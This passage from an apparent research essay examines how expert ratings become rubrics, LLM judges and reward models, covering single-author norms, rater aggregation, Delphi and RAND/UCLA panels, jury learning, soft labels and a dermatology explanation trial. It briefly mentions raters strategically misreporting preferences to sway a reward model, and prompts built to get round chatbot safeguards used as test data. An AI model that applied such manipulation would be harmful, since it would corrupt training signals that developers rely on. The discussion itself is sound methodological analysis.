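The choice of criteria mattered more. Spelling and suitable register accounted for 44.7% of the gap, while the pupils came first or tied for first on creativity and natural Korean phrasing. The spelling criterion would have had no effect on training, though, because this kind of training depends on differences between a model's answers and every LLM essay already had full marks for spelling. Creativity scores varied, but the three readers barely agreed on them (single-reader ICCs were below 0.2). A developer who relied on one reader would therefore be training the model on that reader's taste.

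### The model answer becomes the only good one

A reference answer contains many choices that its author never meant as rules. If the doctor's answer about the cough suggests honey, a criterion such as "recommends honey" would penalise an equally sound answer that suggests throat lozenges.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for generating rubrics automatically. A language model compared answers with an expert's reference answer and listed their flaws, which another model call turned into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, so they could penalise correct answers just for being different. The paper gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happened.

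They also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench did not score highly on the benchmark's own physician-written rubrics. Perhaps physicians ask for more in their criteria than they include in their answers. A model trained to imitate the answers would then behave differently from one trained on the rubrics, although both would have learned from experts.

A developer can check for this problem by asking a second expert to answer the same questions independently. If other experts consider the second expert's answers just as good but the judge scores them lower, the judge is probably rewarding resemblance to the first expert.

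A reference answer need not have this effect. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark for German legal reasoning, gave their LLM judge a reference solution but told it to credit defensible alternatives. The judge gave lower scores than human reviewers did to solutions whose wording overlapped heavily with the reference, the opposite of the expected bias. However, they did not test the judge without that instruction. They report that its remaining disagreements with reviewers were concentrated in presentation and in conclusions reached by a different route from the reference solution's.

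### When one expert is the yardstick for the judge

Nagl and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge could replace a human reviewer. They used 45 solutions to 15 exam tasks. People wrote 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and LLMs wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing who had written it. The expert who created the task also graded its solutions, but not blind.

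The test compares the judge with each reviewer in turn to see which comes closer to a reference grade. To pass, the judge must match or beat at least half of the reviewers, with some allowance in its favour. The reference can be the other reviewers' grades or the creator's grade alone. If only the creator's grade is used, a judge can pass by sharing the creator's quirks.

GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, whichever reference Nagl and colleagues used, but it matched none of them on LLM-written solutions when the creator was the reference. All six judges they tried did worse on LLM-written text.

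So the single expert was not the only cause of the failure, and who wrote the solution mattered at least as much. The sample is also small. With five reviewers, the result can only move in steps of 20 percentage points, and a result of three out of five has a confidence interval of 15% to 95%. The failure still deserves attention because developers mostly grade LLM-written text. It may have happened because LLMs more often take a route the creator did not have in mind.

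### One rater supplies most of the data

A reward model often learns from pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Suppose one doctor prefers an answer that names symptoms to a general one 90% of the time, and four others each prefer it 30% of the time. If all five rate the same number of pairs, the answer that names symptoms wins 42% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.32 lower than the general one. If the first doctor supplies 70% of the comparisons, it wins 72% and scores 0.94 higher. Training then favours her preference over that of the other four only because she had more time to rate answers.

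Data dominated by one rater would also look cleaner, since one person usually contradicts herself less than five people contradict each other. A developer can check for that rater's influence by counting ratings per person, retraining the reward model without the most prolific rater's data, and seeing which preferences reverse.

How much the choice of expert matters depends on the task. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. A reward model trained mostly on one of those graders could differ greatly from one trained on another. In HealthBench, by contrast, 186 physicians shared the work, and removing the seven most unusual barely changed the disagreement rate.

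### An LLM judge learns from one expert's comments

Developers can also put an expert's past verdicts and comments into an LLM judge's prompt as examples. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely a judge then follows that person. In the study, 32 trained annotators, who were not domain experts, compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose one or neither. They later explained their choices aloud while watching a replay of their work.

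The recommended judge correctly predicted 48.2% of an annotator's choices about harmlessness without examples, and 58.1% when given eight of that annotator's other verdicts and explanations. Across all the set-ups, the judges adapted slightly to the individual, as an annotator's own examples worked better than other people's by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness.

When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted that annotator's choice about 36% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. Overall, they did not reliably do better than a rule that always predicted the annotator's most frequent choice. The judges were older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may predict annotators' choices better.

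The effect was no clearer in a legal test. Namazov and colleagues gave three open models Expert B's comments on four human rights cases as examples and asked them to judge passages from a fifth. With the examples, Gemma agreed with Expert B more on both questions than it did without them, Llama agreed less on both, and Mixtral agreed more on one and less on the other. With only 30 sets of passages, these changes could easily be due to chance.

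A model trained with such a judge would probably learn a mixture of the expert's standard and the judge's own, while its developer believed it was learning only the expert's. The developer could help detect this by replacing the examples with a second expert's comments. If few verdicts changed, the judge would be relying mainly on its own standard, but if many changed, the comments would be adding rules that the spec does not state.

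### Where the rules are silent

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on one expert when a rubric has a gap. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges scored the same 15 exam answers, five for each of three questions. All had the official grading rules and a model answer.

The grading rules were clear for two of the questions. The examiners agreed fairly well on those 10 answers, with an alpha of 0.75, and so did the three LLMs that the researchers studied most closely. The third question was about when a company is bound by its directors' acts. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, leaving out the exception for people who act in good faith, which was decisive in the model answer. The grading rules give a correct conclusion 0 or 1 points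 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", but they do not cover this omission, which caused a sharp split on three of the question's five answers.

| Disputed answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

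According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, all six raters noticed that the section was missing but disagreed about how much that mattered. This suggests that their standards differed, although the examiners never discussed it.

In the main round of grading, each examiner marked all 50 answers to one question, and B marked this one. If A had marked it instead, these three answers would have scored four to six points lower. The exam was only a mock, but with 30 points available and a pass mark of 15, that difference was large enough to decide whether a student passed.

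Akarajaradwong and colleagues place 22 of the 26 LLMs in or near the range of B and C, three in the middle, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, near A. Even Nano scored two of the answers 1 and 0.5 but gave the third a 5.5.

The number 22 overstates how many models shared B and C's view. An LLM was counted with B and C if it averaged at least 5 on the three disputed answers, and the examiners' average on the other 12 answers was about 6. A judge that gave every answer a 6 without reading it would have qualified. GPT-5.4 Mini qualified by crediting the correct conclusion regardless of the reasoning. The study is more convincing in showing that the models didn't share A's view, since none of them consistently graded as A did.

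The LLMs did not all converge on the undisputed answers either. DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale averaged 4.71 on those 12 and GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 7.41.

### Why agreement with a panel favours the majority

Developers commonly choose an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with human experts. Suppose a share *q* of the answers is disputed, and a share *m* of the panel holds the majority view of them. Take two judges that do equally well on everything else. On the disputed answers, the first always sides with the majority and agrees with a share *m* of the experts. The second sides with the minority and agrees with 1 − *m*. The first judge's lead in overall agreement is therefore

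$$q\,m - q\,(1 - m) = q\,(2m - 1)$$

In the Thai study, three of the 15 answers were disputed and two of the three examiners were in the majority, so the lead is 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7 percentage points. The calculation does not involve who is right. A judge that graded like A would lose even if A's reading were the better one, unless it made up the 7 points elsewhere. (Comparing judges with the panel's average score has a different flaw, because a judge that gave all three disputed answers a 5 would come closest although no examiner gave any of them a 5.)

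Akarajaradwong and colleagues did not choose their 26 models for agreement with the examiners, so selection cannot explain why almost none graded like A. Selection would add to a lean the models already had.

A developer who prefers A's view also cannot get it by choosing the model whose scores correlate best with A's. Over all 15 answers, that model was Kimi K2.6, with a correlation of 0.75, but it averaged 5.17 on the disputed answers, where A averaged 1.33. The correlation came mostly from answers on which the examiners agreed with one another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that overall accuracy or correlation with human preferences can hide a judge's peculiarities. To get A's standard, the developer would have to write it into the rubric, for instance as "an answer that omits the deciding provision scores at most 2", and then check the judge on answers with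 that fault.

### The case for a single author

Despite these risks, there are good reasons to let one person write the norms. A single author can make them fit together, for example by deciding how "say how sure you are" applies when another norm requires a firm conclusion. She can also take responsibility for them. If graders ask whether an implied warning counts, she can explain what the criterion means and correct it. And she can leave things out, which committees find hard because each member has a favourite requirement and little reason to oppose anyone else's.

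Tkachenko and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this last point. Their method drafts five rubrics for each task and selects one. The selected draft's rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.364 with those from expert-written rubrics. Combining all five drafts raised the correlation to 0.402 but produced about 103 criteria per task. The full method, which adds missing criteria to the selected draft and deletes bad ones, reached 0.428 with about 32 criteria. This suggests that an author should collect ideas widely and then remove many of them. However, one language model wrote all five drafts, so they lacked the conflicts that real experts would bring.

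A single author is a good choice when experts agree on the core of a norm and differ over style. If doctors agree that the patient needs to know when to seek help, one of them can decide whether that advice comes first or last. The others lose little, and users get consistent answers.

The arrangement fails when the author settles a disputed question of content and the developer presents the result as the profession's view. Suppose Examiner A had written a legal explanation norm alone. The model would learn that a correct conclusion is almost worthless without the deciding provision, and users would assume that lawyers generally think so, although two of the three examiners disagreed. The developer may still have good reasons to adopt A's rule, since readers can't check a legal conclusion without knowing which provision decides it, but it should present the rule as its own choice.

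### Testing the standard on outsiders

Style and content are sometimes hard to separate. For example, moving a doubt from the first sentence to the last may change what the reader remembers, even though it looks like a change of style. So the developer should test whether a norm still works in explanations that aren't written in its author's style.

Someone other than the author would write four answers to each of, say, 100 questions. Two would meet the norm and two would break it, and each pair would have one answer in the author's style and one in a second style. All four should be equally accurate and about equally long. Experts from outside the author's school who had no part in writing the norm would rate the answers without knowing which style was the author's. The developer's LLM judge or reward model would score the same answers.

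| Outside experts | Developer's judge | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer answers that meet the norm, in either style | Same pattern | The norm works independently of the author's style |
| Prefer answers that meet the norm, in either style | Marks down the unfamiliar style | The author's style has become part of the standard |
| Prefer answers that meet the norm only in the other style | Prefers the author's style | The author's style puts other experts off |
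| Don't prefer answers that meet the norm | Prefers them | The content itself is disputed |

The number of questions matters because individual ratings are noisy. If the random error in one rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, a half-point penalty for the unfamiliar style would be easy to detect over 100 questions, but over 10 questions it could be due to chance.

Which outsiders the developer chooses matters even more. If B had written the Thai norm and the developer had tested it on C, the developer would have found nothing wrong, because C graded the disputed answers almost exactly as B did. Experts from another hospital or law school may have learned from the same textbooks as the author. The developer should look for people known to disagree with the author, and ask them first what they would have written instead.

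## How can the ratings of disagreeing experts be combined?

A developer that consults experts from several schools of thought gets conflicting scores but has only one model to train. Each way of combining the scores depends on an assumption about why they conflict, and the choice of method can determine which explanation is rated highest.

Suppose three doctors, Ames, Bose and Cole, score three versions of the explanation given to the patient with the two-week cough. Version X lists every symptom for which he should return. Version Y tells him to return if he is worried. Version Z names the two most important symptoms and says when to call.

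| Version | Ames | Bose | Cole | Mean | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: every warning symptom | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 | 2 |
| Y: "come back if you're worried" | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Z: two symptoms and when to call | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |

### Averages and votes

The simplest method is to average each version's scores and pick the version with the highest mean. That selects Z, which is nobody's favourite but acceptable to all three doctors. Averaging works best when experts share a standard and differ because of random error, since errors in opposite directions cancel. It also assumes that a 4 means the same thing to every doctor.

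In a majority vote, each doctor names a favourite. X wins by two votes to one, although Bose gave it the lowest possible score. A vote makes sense if one version is right and each expert is more likely than not to recognise it, but it ignores how strongly anyone objects. The median, a common protection against extreme raters, also ignores the strength of Bose's objection here. X's median is 5 and Z's is 4, so X wins again.

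Which result is better depends on why Bose disliked X. The developer would be better off ignoring Bose's score of 1 if Bose misread X, but it is the most useful score in the table if Bose gave it after watching patients panic over long lists of symptoms.

An average can also be less accurate than the best rater in it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSPF*, tested how well three reward models predicted people's choices between AI answers. The best one predicted 60.4% of the choices, but the average of all three predicted only 56.5%. The same could happen to a panel with one specialist and two doctors who rarely see the condition.

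### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better instead of asking for scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model trained on such comparisons, pooled from many raters, ranks answers by their Borda count. This is an old voting rule that rewards an answer for each rival it beats:

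$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here *A* is the set of answers and *p*(*a*,*b*) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, with an answer counted as tying with itself. Two of the three doctors prefer X to Z, two prefer X to Y, and two prefer Z to Y. The Borda counts are therefore 0.61 for X, 0.50 for Z and 0.39 for Y, and the reward model favours X. A model fitted to the doctors' scores by least squares would learn the means and favour Z. The doctors' opinions are the same in both cases, and only the form of the question has changed. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.)

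Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is. If Bose had given X a 3 instead of a 1, the three doctors would have made the same comparisons, although X's mean would have risen to 4.33, above Z's. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly improves the answers for most users and badly harms the students who need the money.

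Raters who understand the rule also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Bose cannot make Y win, but could raise Z to a tie with X by claiming to prefer Z to Y. The same tactic works on averages. If Ames lowered Z's score from 4 to 1, its mean would fall to 3.0 and X would win.

As a partial remedy, they train the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. X would get a wide range and Z a narrow one, so a cautious developer could mark X down for the risk that some experts would reject it. They tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for avoiding harm. When prompts were designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, penalising answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers.

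### When an average is a real compromise

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, their study of three psychiatrists, that averaged ratings "effectively erase grounded professional philosophies". Whether averaging does this depends on what the experts disagree about.

Suppose two psychiatrists rate two versions of a reply to someone in distress, which differ only in whether they remind the reader that an AI is speaking. One psychiatrist gives the version with the reminder a 5 and the version without it a 1, and the other does the reverse. Both versions average 3. Those averages give a reward model no basis for scoring one above the other, so other features of the replies, such as length or warmth, will determine whether the trained model includes the reminder. If the profession is evenly divided, asking more psychiatrists will make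 the average more precise but still won't show whether to include the reminder.

The dispute between Psychiatrists A and C over disclaimers was much like this, and the argument is sound there, but it fails for version Z. Each doctor gave Z a 4, so its mean is 4.0 and each judged it acceptable by his or her own standard. X has a similar mean, 3.67, even though one doctor rejected it. A developer who uses means should therefore also check the lowest score.

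Averaging can select a compromise only if someone has written one. Without Z on the list, X would have the highest mean. So before concluding that two outlooks are incompatible, a developer should draft versions between them and have the experts score those too. Even the dispute over the reminder might allow a compromise, such as a single notice at the start of a conversation, or a notice only when the user begins to treat the chatbot as a therapist. If both psychiatrists gave one of these a 4, the dispute would be narrower than it had seemed, but if one of them insisted on a reminder in every reply, the developer would have to choose between their views.

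Jafari and colleagues have published their ratings, which would allow a direct test: counting how many of the 90 messages had at least one reply, among those from the four models, that all three psychiatrists rated 4 or higher. The count may be high for empathy or practical advice. For disclaimers it can be at most 28, because psychiatrist C gave all but 28 of the 360 replies a 2.

Their practical advice is more moderate than their claim about averages. They suggest measuring reliability for each factor, averaging the ratings where it is adequate and using other methods where it is not. But low reliability can come from random error, which averaging more raters' scores would reduce. A developer also cannot tell from low reliability whether a compromise exists.

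### Asking the experts to agree

In adjudication, a senior expert reads the disputed answer, and sometimes the raters' reasons, and gives the final score. If Bose is the senior doctor, Y wins, even though both colleagues gave it a 1. This means every version in the table wins under at least one method. Adjudication assumes that the question has a right answer and that the senior expert is more likely to know it. When the dispute is about standards, adjudication makes one doctor's preference the norm.

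The experts could instead meet and talk until they agree. But according to *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice*, one person may dominate the discussion, people may be unwilling to give up long-held views in front of others, and the group may report a unanimous decision that some members privately reject.

The Delphi method tries to avoid these problems by keeping answers anonymous. RAND, the American research organisation, developed it in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. The organisers send a questionnaire to a panel, often of 15 to 30 people, who rate each statement and can comment on it. The organisers then return a summary of how the answers were spread, and the members rate the statements again. Most studies run two to four rounds.

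Delphi is based on the assumption that some disagreement comes from arguments or facts the experts haven't considered, so seeing each other's answers will help. The comments could also lead a panel that began with only X and Y to propose Z, an option that averaging the ratings couldn't produce. However, members may move towards the majority just because it is the majority. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it, since everyone sees the summary.

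The outcome also depends on what share of members must agree, which varies between studies. *Towards a definition of refractory neuropathic pain for epidemiological research* notes that some accept 51% while others require 60% to 80%. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* required 75% in two consecutive ratings. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as approval, 67% of the doctors approve of X, which is a consensus at the 51% threshold but not at 75%, while Z reaches consensus at any threshold.

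Labels can also hide a split. *Enhancing Patient-Centered Health Technology Assessment* defined "dissensus" as at least 80% of the panel disagreeing with a statement, which is a consensus against it. A statement that divided the panel evenly would fall under "low level of agreement", as would one on which most members had no strong view.

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which medical panels use to judge when a treatment is suitable, handles splits better. Panel members rate detailed cases from 1 to 9. On the rating sheet in Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues' *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, for example, they rate heart surgery for patients who have severe angina despite the best drug treatment, with separate ratings depending on which arteries are diseased and how well the heart pumps. The members usually discuss their first ratings and then rate again, but they don't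 have to agree. If they disagree, the treatment counts as uncertain, whatever the median is. Otherwise, it counts as appropriate if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3.

According to *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives*, a panel of eight to ten disagrees under the method if at least three members rate a case from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9.

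In the cough example, a panel could have nine doctors, three who think like each of the original three, with their scores stretched to the longer scale. X gets six 9s and three 1s. Its median is 9, but the panel disagrees, so X is uncertain. Y is uncertain for the same reason. Z gets nine 7s and counts as appropriate. The developer learns that Z is acceptable and that X is disputed, which a mean of 3.67 does not show. The test has a cut-off, though. If only two of the nine doctors had rejected X, the panel would have counted as agreeing, and X would have been appropriate with a median of 9.

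### Modelling each rater

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) kept every rater's opinion available until the developer chose whose should count. They used 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4, and most of the 17,280 raters had rated about 20 comments.

Their method first trains a model to predict how each rater would score a new comment. Like a film recommendation system, the model learns from the text, the rater's past scores and groups the rater belongs to, such as an age group or political party. The developer then chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries with this makeup, predicts each juror's score and averages the scores within each jury. For a yes-or-no question, it takes a majority vote instead. It uses the median jury's verdict as the final one,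 and the developer can also see how often other juries decide differently.

On the five-point scale, the predictions missed individual raters' scores by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a model that makes one prediction for everyone. Predicting from the raters' groups alone reduced the error to 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, and people in the same group still differed a good deal.

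When online moderators designed juries, the jury system classified 14% of the comments differently than an ordinary model did. Some of those differences may reflect better predictions rather than different jurors, since the jury system also predicted the average of existing raters' scores more accurately.

Jury learning still requires the developer to choose a method for combining the jurors' scores. Suppose a developer fills twelve seats with doctors who think like Ames or like Bose. If the developer averages their scores, Z wins unless one side has at least ten seats (with nine, there is a tie). If the jurors vote for their first choices, X or Y needs only seven seats to win. The advantage of jury learning is that the developer has to decide openly who sits on the jury.

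It is hard to decide what each seat on an expert panel should represent. Medical specialty may be a poor basis for assigning seats, since it explained little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they rate anything, so that a developer could reserve seats for those who prioritize safety or those who prioritize keeping the user engaged. That would require several psychiatrists with each outlook, and their own study had only one who prioritized safety, Psychiatrist A.

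More recently, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams used models to predict both the spread of ratings for a text and each rater's answer. The three best systems predicted each rater's answer first, then derived the spread from those predictions.

The systems' accuracy varied greatly between datasets. In one dataset, 506 raters judged whether online replies were ironic. The winning system got 28.9% of their individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer, and no other system clearly beat that guess. In another dataset, the same four people rated how closely 500 pairs of questions matched in meaning. The best system was off by an average of 8% of the scale's length, compared with 36% for the simple guess.

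The second dataset looks more like an expert panel, with only four raters and many ratings from each. But the leading systems also used explanations those raters had written, so the small number of raters may not be the main reason for the systems' success. Every rater in the competition also appeared in the training data, so the results provide no evidence that a model of three psychiatrists would predict a fourth's ratings.

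### Training on the whole spread of ratings

Another option is to train a model on the shares of raters who gave each answer, which researchers call soft labels. For version X, the target would be a two-thirds chance of a 5 and a one-third chance of a 1. Training then reduces the gap between these shares *h* and the model's predicted probabilities *p*, usually measured by

$$\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, p) = \sum_k h_k \log \frac{h_k}{p_k}$$

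where *k* runs over the possible scores. The gap is zero only if the model predicts the same shares as the raters. A prediction of 3.67 for X would describe nobody, whereas the full spread describes all three doctors.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this should be the normal way to train, on the grounds that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity. But the method doesn't distinguish ambiguity from carelessness. If Bose clicked the wrong button, the model will still learn that a third of doctors reject X. Developers should remove errors first, for instance by asking raters to review their own reasons anonymously, as in *VariErr NLI*.

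When the ratings are sound, training a model on the full spread of ratings instead of the majority vote makes its uncertainty better match people's disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 people's judgements on whether the first sentence implied the second. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.487 when it was trained on majority votes and 0.643 when it was trained on the full spread. Making the model less confident about every pair by the same amount did not help. Accuracy on the majority's answer barely changed, at 77.8% compared with 76.9%.

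Keeping the full spread of labels can also improve accuracy when the material is ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that, on ambiguous images, keeping the spread added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points beyond the effect of correcting the majority label.

These models sort sentences and images. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in models that write answers, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They collected ratings from 1,095 members of the public in the United States and Germany, and trained seven models to give less toxic answers, handling the same ratings in five ways.

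| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Mean of the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, and they found no clear difference between the two. Using only unanimous ratings probably did poorly because raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, which would have left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers to learn from.

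The most informative comparison is between the mean and the majority vote, because both reduce each answer's ratings to a single rating. The mean did much better, perhaps because it includes a minority's strong objection, which a majority vote discards. This result supports averaging for qualities that come in degrees, such as toxicity, but it is little evidence about yes-or-no norms. Lower toxicity also does not show that the models reflected the minority's views in any other way.

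### The price of keeping disagreement

Preserving disagreement requires many more ratings, because a small panel often misses a minority altogether. If 20% of doctors would reject an explanation, the chance that none of three randomly chosen doctors does so is

$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

With ten doctors the chance is 11%, and with twenty it is about 1%. Kohli measured the effect on training by giving the model judgements from only some of the 100 people. The table shows how much of the full improvement the model achieved with each number of raters.

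| Raters per item | Matching the spread | Recognising disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few raters per item can show roughly how opinion divides on average, but finding out which explanations are disputed takes 20 to 50. According to Kohli, most datasets have three to five. With twenty psychiatrists instead of three, the 360 mental health replies would have needed 7,200 readings instead of 1,080. The exact numbers will differ for explanations, but few developers could afford twenty specialists for every answer. They could use large panels for a sample of answers under each norm and small panels for the rest.

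A developer who adds more raters must still decide whose views to include. If most of the raters are hospital specialists, the resulting "distribution of medical opinion" will mostly reflect the views of hospital specialists. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and community health workers may have their own standards for a good reply, which recruiting more psychiatrists would not capture.

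Finally, a model that has learned the whole spread of opinion still has to write one answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to make a language model's answers follow the distribution of human values. Doing this could work badly for explanation norms. If 60% of psychiatrists want every reply to disclose that an AI is speaking and 40% do not, a model that matched them would include the disclosure in 60% of its replies, apparently at random, which neither group asked for.

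The developer could have the model describe both views, which may suit a lawyer researching a disputed point but not someone in distress. Otherwise the developer needs a rule for choosing. One possible rule is to exclude every version that any expert scored below 3, then pick the one with the highest mean from the rest. This rule selects Z for the cough but nothing for the reminder, because at least one expert gave each reply a 1.

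## Can the effect on readers settle what experts dispute?

The three doctors in the cough example, Ames, Bose and Cole, disagreed about whether to list every symptom that should bring the patient back. Part of their disagreement may be about what patients will do. Suppose Ames expects the full list to bring back people with pneumonia, while Bose expects it to frighten healthy people into needless visits. A developer could give each version to several hundred patients and record who returns and how ill they are, instead of asking the doctors which version they prefer.

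Trials of this kind have found effects that ratings missed. But someone still has to decide which effects count as good and how long to wait for them, and experts disagree about that too.

### What to measure

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that researchers who test explanations on readers commonly measure four outcomes. A poor explanation can do well on any one of them.

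| Outcome | What researchers count | How a poor explanation can do well |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Correct answers to questions about the subject or the model | The questions only ask readers to repeat the text |
| Correct decisions | Decisions that match the right answer | The AI is usually right and readers copy it |
| Detecting mistakes | Wrong AI answers that readers reject | Readers reject everything |
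| Appropriate reliance | Right AI answers that readers follow, and wrong ones they reject | The trial contains too few wrong answers to show the danger |

Studies need to measure readers' reliance on an AI separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Overall accuracy combines the two, so it can rise while readers get worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

### Skin images and four kinds of explanation

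A large trial with laypeople and doctors shows why the two figures matter. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's advice about photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

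The 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Every participant saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows by how many percentage points the advice raised or lowered laypeople's accuracy.

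| Format | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when the AI was wrong, because it made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves had different shapes. A layperson could see some asymmetry in the photograph but had no way of knowing that harmless moles can be asymmetric too.

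Expert ratings would not have predicted this. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness, with only fair to moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappas of 0.42 and 0.37). Laypeople tended to trust the written explanations whether the dermatologists had rated them high or low. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

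### Were the doctors harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Working alone, they got the first diagnosis right 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction added 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation 17.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever the format.

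The lead author told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas for other readers it may become part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. On their own, the physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose, while laypeople started at about 70%. The physicians also often didn't follow correct advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. When all three of their diagnoses counted, they were right about 60% of the time, so many apparently listed the AI's answer without putting it first.

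The researchers tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same task. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. But a student who ignored the AI would also fit that definition if they could diagnose only the cases the AI got right, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the students deferred.

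For the physicians, the written explanation added the least accuracy but gave them a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with it and 0.08 without any AI. The explanation's timing also had an effect, which a norm about content alone would not address. The share of physicians who were deferential was 19 points higher when the written explanation came before their own diagnosis than when it came afterwards.

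The trial also doesn't test any particular norm. GPT-4V wrote each explanation in a single attempt, from a prompt that Xu and colleagues say may have encouraged a confident tone. To find out whether the norm "say how sure you are" would have protected laypeople, a developer would need to compare the same explanation with and without a statement of uncertainty.

### How often must the AI be wrong?

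A developer who had only the laypeople's results would face a choice. Let version X be the written explanation and version Y the bare prediction. X leads to better decisions when the AI is right, and Y when it is wrong, so the better version depends on the AI's error rate *e*. If *g* is the gain in accuracy when the AI is right and *l* is the loss when it is wrong, the average effect of a version is

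$$g(1-e) - l\,e$$

Setting the two versions equal gives the break-even rate:

$$e^* = \frac{g_X - g_Y}{(g_X - g_Y) + (l_X - l_Y)} = \frac{13.4 - 8.6}{(13.4 - 8.6) + (21.1 - 14.6)} = \frac{4.8}{11.3} \approx 0.42$$

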